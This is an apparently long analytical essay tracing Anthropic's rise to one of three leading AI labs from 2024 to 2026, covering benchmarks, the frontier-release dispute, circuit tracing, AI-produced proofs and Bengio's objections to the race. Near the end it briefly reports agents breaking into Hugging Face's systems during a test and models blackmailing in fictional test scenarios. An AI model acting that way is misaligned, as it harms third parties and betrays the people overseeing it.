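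Most of Anthropic's comparisons were with the original GPT-4, then a year old. OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo did better than Opus on most of the tests where outsiders could compare the two, and Anthropic mentioned GPT-4 Turbo's higher scores in a footnote. Independent trials were mixed but favourable. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* reported how the model handled challenges that the newsletter had already given to Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Gemini had lagged behind GPT-4 Turbo in several ways, but Claude 3 seemed to be "the real deal". On 267 word puzzles from the New York Times game Connections, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3 and the smaller Gemini Pro 14.2.

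Later that month Opus reached first place on Chatbot Arena. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* noted that GPT-4 had fallen to second for the first time since its launch, and that all three Claude 3 models were in the top ten. Opus led by 1,253 points to 1,251, so it would be expected to win about 50.3% of direct votes against GPT-4. By 12 April a new version of GPT-4 was back in first place, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus* (2024), although Opus still led on longer questions.

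Even a tie was a big change from 2022. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that the best available models came from a company other than OpenAI for the first time, and that it had taken a year for anyone to catch up with GPT-4. By this measure, Anthropic joined the leaders in March 2024, almost two and a half years after the forecast. It did so by releasing a product, without publishing a paper that explained how to build a similar one.

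### The dispute over the frontier

Claude 3 angered some people in the AI safety community, who believed Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence".

Their strongest evidence came from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, who said Amodei had given him the impression of a commitment to "not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen talked with Amodei in October 2022 and similarly understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research but release only the second-best to the public, waiting for a competitor to move first. Amodei had also said on a podcast that Anthropic should not race ahead or build much bigger models than other labs, and that its safety work needed models "reasonably close to state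 of the art".

Critics contrasted these remarks with a prediction in a leaked investor pitch that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". If Amodei had told investors he wanted an unbeatable lead and told others he would avoid one, he had misled somebody. Branwen thought the two statements could be consistent, since a company can be far ahead without releasing its best model. Others doubted that investors would put billions into a company that planned to sell the second-best product.

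Anthropic did not issue a formal statement to clear up the matter, but some of its employees replied. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, said he had never understood the company to be ruling out advances in the state of the art. He described its earlier strategy as a vaguer one of thinking carefully about each release and improving capabilities for the sake of safety research. Since September 2023, he said, the limits had been set by the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's pledge not to train or release models above certain levels of capability until it has strong enough safety measures. The policy does not require Anthropic to stay behind its rivals.

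Other defenders argued that Claude 3 had not advanced the frontier much, since it was about as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. One of them softened this view after using Opus for a day and finding it noticeably better than GPT-4 at coding and mathematics. The essay *Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the release on economic grounds. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices and attract most of the investment, whereas several equal competitors would divide the investment and could expect lower profits. This might slow the race, but competition could just as easily push each company to release models sooner. Perrigo described critics who made that objection to Anthropic's frontier models in general.

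No public document shows that Anthropic made a binding promise, so the charge that it broke one is unproven. But Moskovitz and Branwen had both talked to Amodei and reached nearly the same understanding, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic probably did intend, at least for a time, to avoid leading with its public releases. It also benefited from that impression, because some people who held it might not have supported or joined an ordinary competitor to OpenAI. If the intention changed, the company should have said so clearly.

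Anthropic's next release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, weakened the argument that the company was holding back. Launched on 20 June 2024, it cost a fifth as much to use as Claude 3 Opus and did better on most tests. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, it came second overall, behind OpenAI's new GPT-4o, and first for coding. TIME called Anthropic a leading competitor to OpenAI and had recently named it one of the year's 100 most influential companies. TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, also runs Salesforce, an investor in Anthropic, but by then the Chatbot Arena votes supported much the same view. In November Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion.

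## 2025 and 2026: one of three leading labs

At the end of 2024, Anthropic had one of the best public models but had published nothing comparable to AlphaGo. The forecast tied a lab's standing to its published research, but Anthropic achieved the two at different times. It was a leading lab in early 2026 and published its first results on the scale of the forecast's yardsticks that October and November.

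### From Claude 4 to Fable 5.2

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and opened its coding tool, Claude Code, to all customers after a preview in February. Claude Code is an agent that takes a task from a programmer, reads and edits the project's files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

Claude Mythos Preview followed in the spring of 2026. It was so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. By June the company also had Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That month a US export directive barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone to comply, and announced on 1 July that it had restored access. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November.

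The research group Epoch AI compares such models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. It then looks for the values that best fit all the known results under this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

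A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because the fit covers every benchmark at once, it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch originally set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174, five points above the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lead was equivalent to about four months of progress. On 17 November, Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

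### The State of AI Report's ranking

Benaich, one of the two forecasters, first placed Anthropic among the leaders in 2026. In his launch essay for the 2025 report (Air Street Press, 2025), he put OpenAI in the lead and called China "a credible and popular #2", with the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models a few points behind on reasoning and coding. He added that DeepMind's models tended to stay on top of leaderboards for longer than OpenAI's. He praised Anthropic only for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, which ChatGPT and Gemini already supported.

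The ranking had changed a year later, when *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described the frontier as "a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google". Anthropic led the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and Google led Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. The three labs match the poles in the 2021 forecast, with DeepMind now part of a larger Google lab. Hogarth, who had invested in Anthropic, was no longer a co-author.

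Revenue supports the ranking. According to Benaich, the combined reported annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. He attributes much of the industry's growth to agents, which call a model repeatedly as they work.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. Fortune described the terms that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote, which leaves public shareholders almost no control. The trust preserves part of Anthropic's earlier plan for an independent committee, which Hogarth and Benaich had admired in 2021.

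### Whether "third pole" is the right description

One problem with the phrase "third pole" is that there may be more than three. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic first on Arena in March 2026, with 1,503 points. The last column below applies the usual formula for such ratings to estimate how often people would prefer Anthropic's model in a direct vote.

| Rival | Arena score | Votes for Anthropic's model |
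|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1,495 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 53% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 61% |

The differences at the top are very small. On these numbers, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, belonged in the leading group as much as OpenAI did. But Arena measures which answers people like, which is little evidence of whether a model can finish a day's programming. Seven months later, Benaich looked at a wider range of evidence and left xAI out of the leading group.

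The Chinese labs have a better claim, though it depends on what a pole is. They were further behind on Arena, but several let anyone download and adapt their models. By October 2025 Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 40% of new adapted models on the sharing site Hugging Face, as Air Street Press reported, and China had overtaken Meta, whose Llama models used to dominate there. If a pole is a centre that other researchers build on, Alibaba may have been one before Anthropic was. But the forecast compared Anthropic with DeepMind and OpenAI, whose standing came mainly from doing things first, and the three-lab description holds up by that test.

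The opposite objection is that "third" understates Anthropic's position. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast of which lab would lead at the end of the year, opens by asking whether Anthropic and Google would "keep ahead of OpenAI". Anthropic was first on Arena in March, on the Intelligence Index in October and on Epoch's index in early November. None of these leads was large, and Google had taken first place on Arena by October. Anthropic was the third of the three labs to arrive, but these results don't support a fixed ranking of them in late 2026.

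### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's most important interpretability work of 2025 addresses a problem described in *Toy Models of Superposition*, that one neuron may represent several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues got around this by training a second network to imitate the MLP blocks of a language model. This network consists of "features". Only a few are active at any moment, and many have a meaning that a person can recognise, such as "Texas" or "a word that rhymes with this one". For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature increases or decreases the activity of the others, and use this to diagram the steps between the prompt and the model's next word.

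A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers could have read this explanation into the diagram, so they tested it on the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the output changed to "Sacramento".

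They also found that the model planned a rhyme in advance, even though it produces one word at a time. They asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which it then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

The method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. It also takes each attention head's attention pattern as given, so it cannot explain the induction heads that Anthropic studied in 2022. Circuit tracing still improves on that earlier work because it applies to a commercial model and includes causal tests, and Anthropic released tools that let others use it on open models. I would rank it below GPT-3, which affected far more than one branch of research.

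### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The mathematical results of 2026 are a much stronger match. The first one Anthropic published concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition names three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and is met if at least one of them has its stated value. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values meets all the conditions.

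With n variables there are 2^n assignments, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Faster methods also took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time. Nobody could prove or refute it, and researchers came to use it as an assumption. If it was true, many other problems had to be hard as well. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers rely on it or on a stronger version.

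The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. It even counts the assignments that work, which is a harder task than finding out whether one exists. An internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to present it more clearly. The running time is

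2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

This falls below 2^(cn) for every c, but only once n is enormous. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is about 0.97n, which saves almost nothing. The exponent would fall to half of n only at about 10^77 variables. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people use for such problems today.

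The result matters for theory instead. Hundreds of proofs that other problems are hard have lost their support, although those problems may still be hard. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) also explains that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Whether P equals NP remains open.

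Claude also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. This check guarantees that the steps prove the theorem stated in the file, but a reader still has to confirm that it matches the theorem in the paper. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), other copies of the model compared the two theorems, and a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read the formal statement by hand. The Lean proof measured time on a theoretical type of machine, and on 6 November another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, reported checks that extend the result to an ordinary computer. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a further simplification a month later.

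OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October, the same day as Anthropic. Its paper gave the same running time as Anthropic's, and its Lean proof gave a slightly weaker one. OpenAI's model, too, had found the algorithm on 16 October.

### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

Anthropic's best-known result came a month later. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as one counts upwards. A simple formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis puts a tight limit on the estimate's error. It is equivalent to saying that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line.

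By August 2026, a research version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, up from 41.6%. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In September, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem was already known to be true, so the work demonstrated stamina and accuracy more than discovery.

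On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, without a paper. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported that the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof the next day, after running several independent checking programs.

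Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question that had been open since the late 1970s. A short calculation gives the determinant of a table of numbers. The permanent has the same formula except that every minus sign becomes a plus, and the theorem implies that no comparably short calculation exists for it. OpenAI released its own proof soon after, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Both proofs have Lean versions.

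### Comparison with GPT, Dota and AlphaGo

Like AlphaGo, the Riemann proof reached a famous goal and left no doubt about the result, and its goal was much older. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis needed less human help. Both results are contributions to mathematics, but they matter to AGI research as evidence of what a machine can do. People valued AlphaGo mainly for the same reason, not for what it contributed to Go.

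OpenAI's parallel results don't count against Anthropic either, since the forecast was that Anthropic would join the leaders, not beat them. OpenAI was probably ahead in this field. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). It also had a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of another million-dollar Millennium Prize Problem. Before the Riemann proof, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that Claude was perhaps not as good as OpenAI's unreleased model at proving theorems, but wrote them up better.

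A more serious difference is that Anthropic published what Claude had proved but very little about how it had made the model, which fits the company's policy of keeping capabilities research private. Silver and colleagues had explained how they built AlphaGo, and Brown and colleagues had given GPT-3's size and training data. Anthropic matched the yardsticks in achievement, in October 2026 at the earliest, but other labs could learn much less from its publications than they had from DeepMind's and OpenAI's.

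### The objection to another leading lab

Hogarth and Benaich welcomed the idea of a third pole. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the competition between the labs is dangerous. He told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the companies admit their products could cause a catastrophe, offer no convincing technical solution, and explain that they are "locked in a race" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

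In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) makes this argument to the labs' employees. He writes that each American company believes it must build self-improving AI first because only it will use the technology morally. They can't all be right, and he sees no evidence that any of them is prepared to do it safely. He argues that a safety team inside such a company doesn't slow the race enough, and that its work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of shipping the next model. On this view, a third lab adds another competitor even if it is careful, and its good reputation attracts people who might otherwise have worked against the race.

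Some people who had worked at Anthropic agreed. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) covered a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, then left the industry and made accusations against both companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test that summer, and Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an equally severe incident partly by luck.

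In the constitution it published for Claude in 2026, Anthropic calls its position a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the field to others. OpenAI and Google were racing before Anthropic released anything, and the Chinese labs would not stop if Anthropic closed. Anthropic had also argued in 2023 that a leading lab can study dangers that weaker models do not show. Benaich cites an Anthropic experiment in which training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories illustrating its values, cut blackmail in fictional test scenarios from 65% to 19%. A leading lab also has bargaining power. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei was offering to restrain a company that was winning when he called for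 slower progress and international coordination.

This is a good argument that the race would exist without Anthropic, but a weaker one that it would be as fast. Rivals now have Anthropic's records to beat, and Anthropic reports that Claude is speeding up its work. By the company's own measure, Claude led 26% of its model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Bengio's point about motives also has some merit, since any competitor could justify staying in the race the same way. Nobody can measure whether Anthropic's safety research makes up for the added speed, because nobody can observe the field without Anthropic. The company's willingness to slow down is easier to judge. By October 2026 it had described rollbacks and pauses to selected research, but it released Fable 5.2 a month after Bengio's letter.
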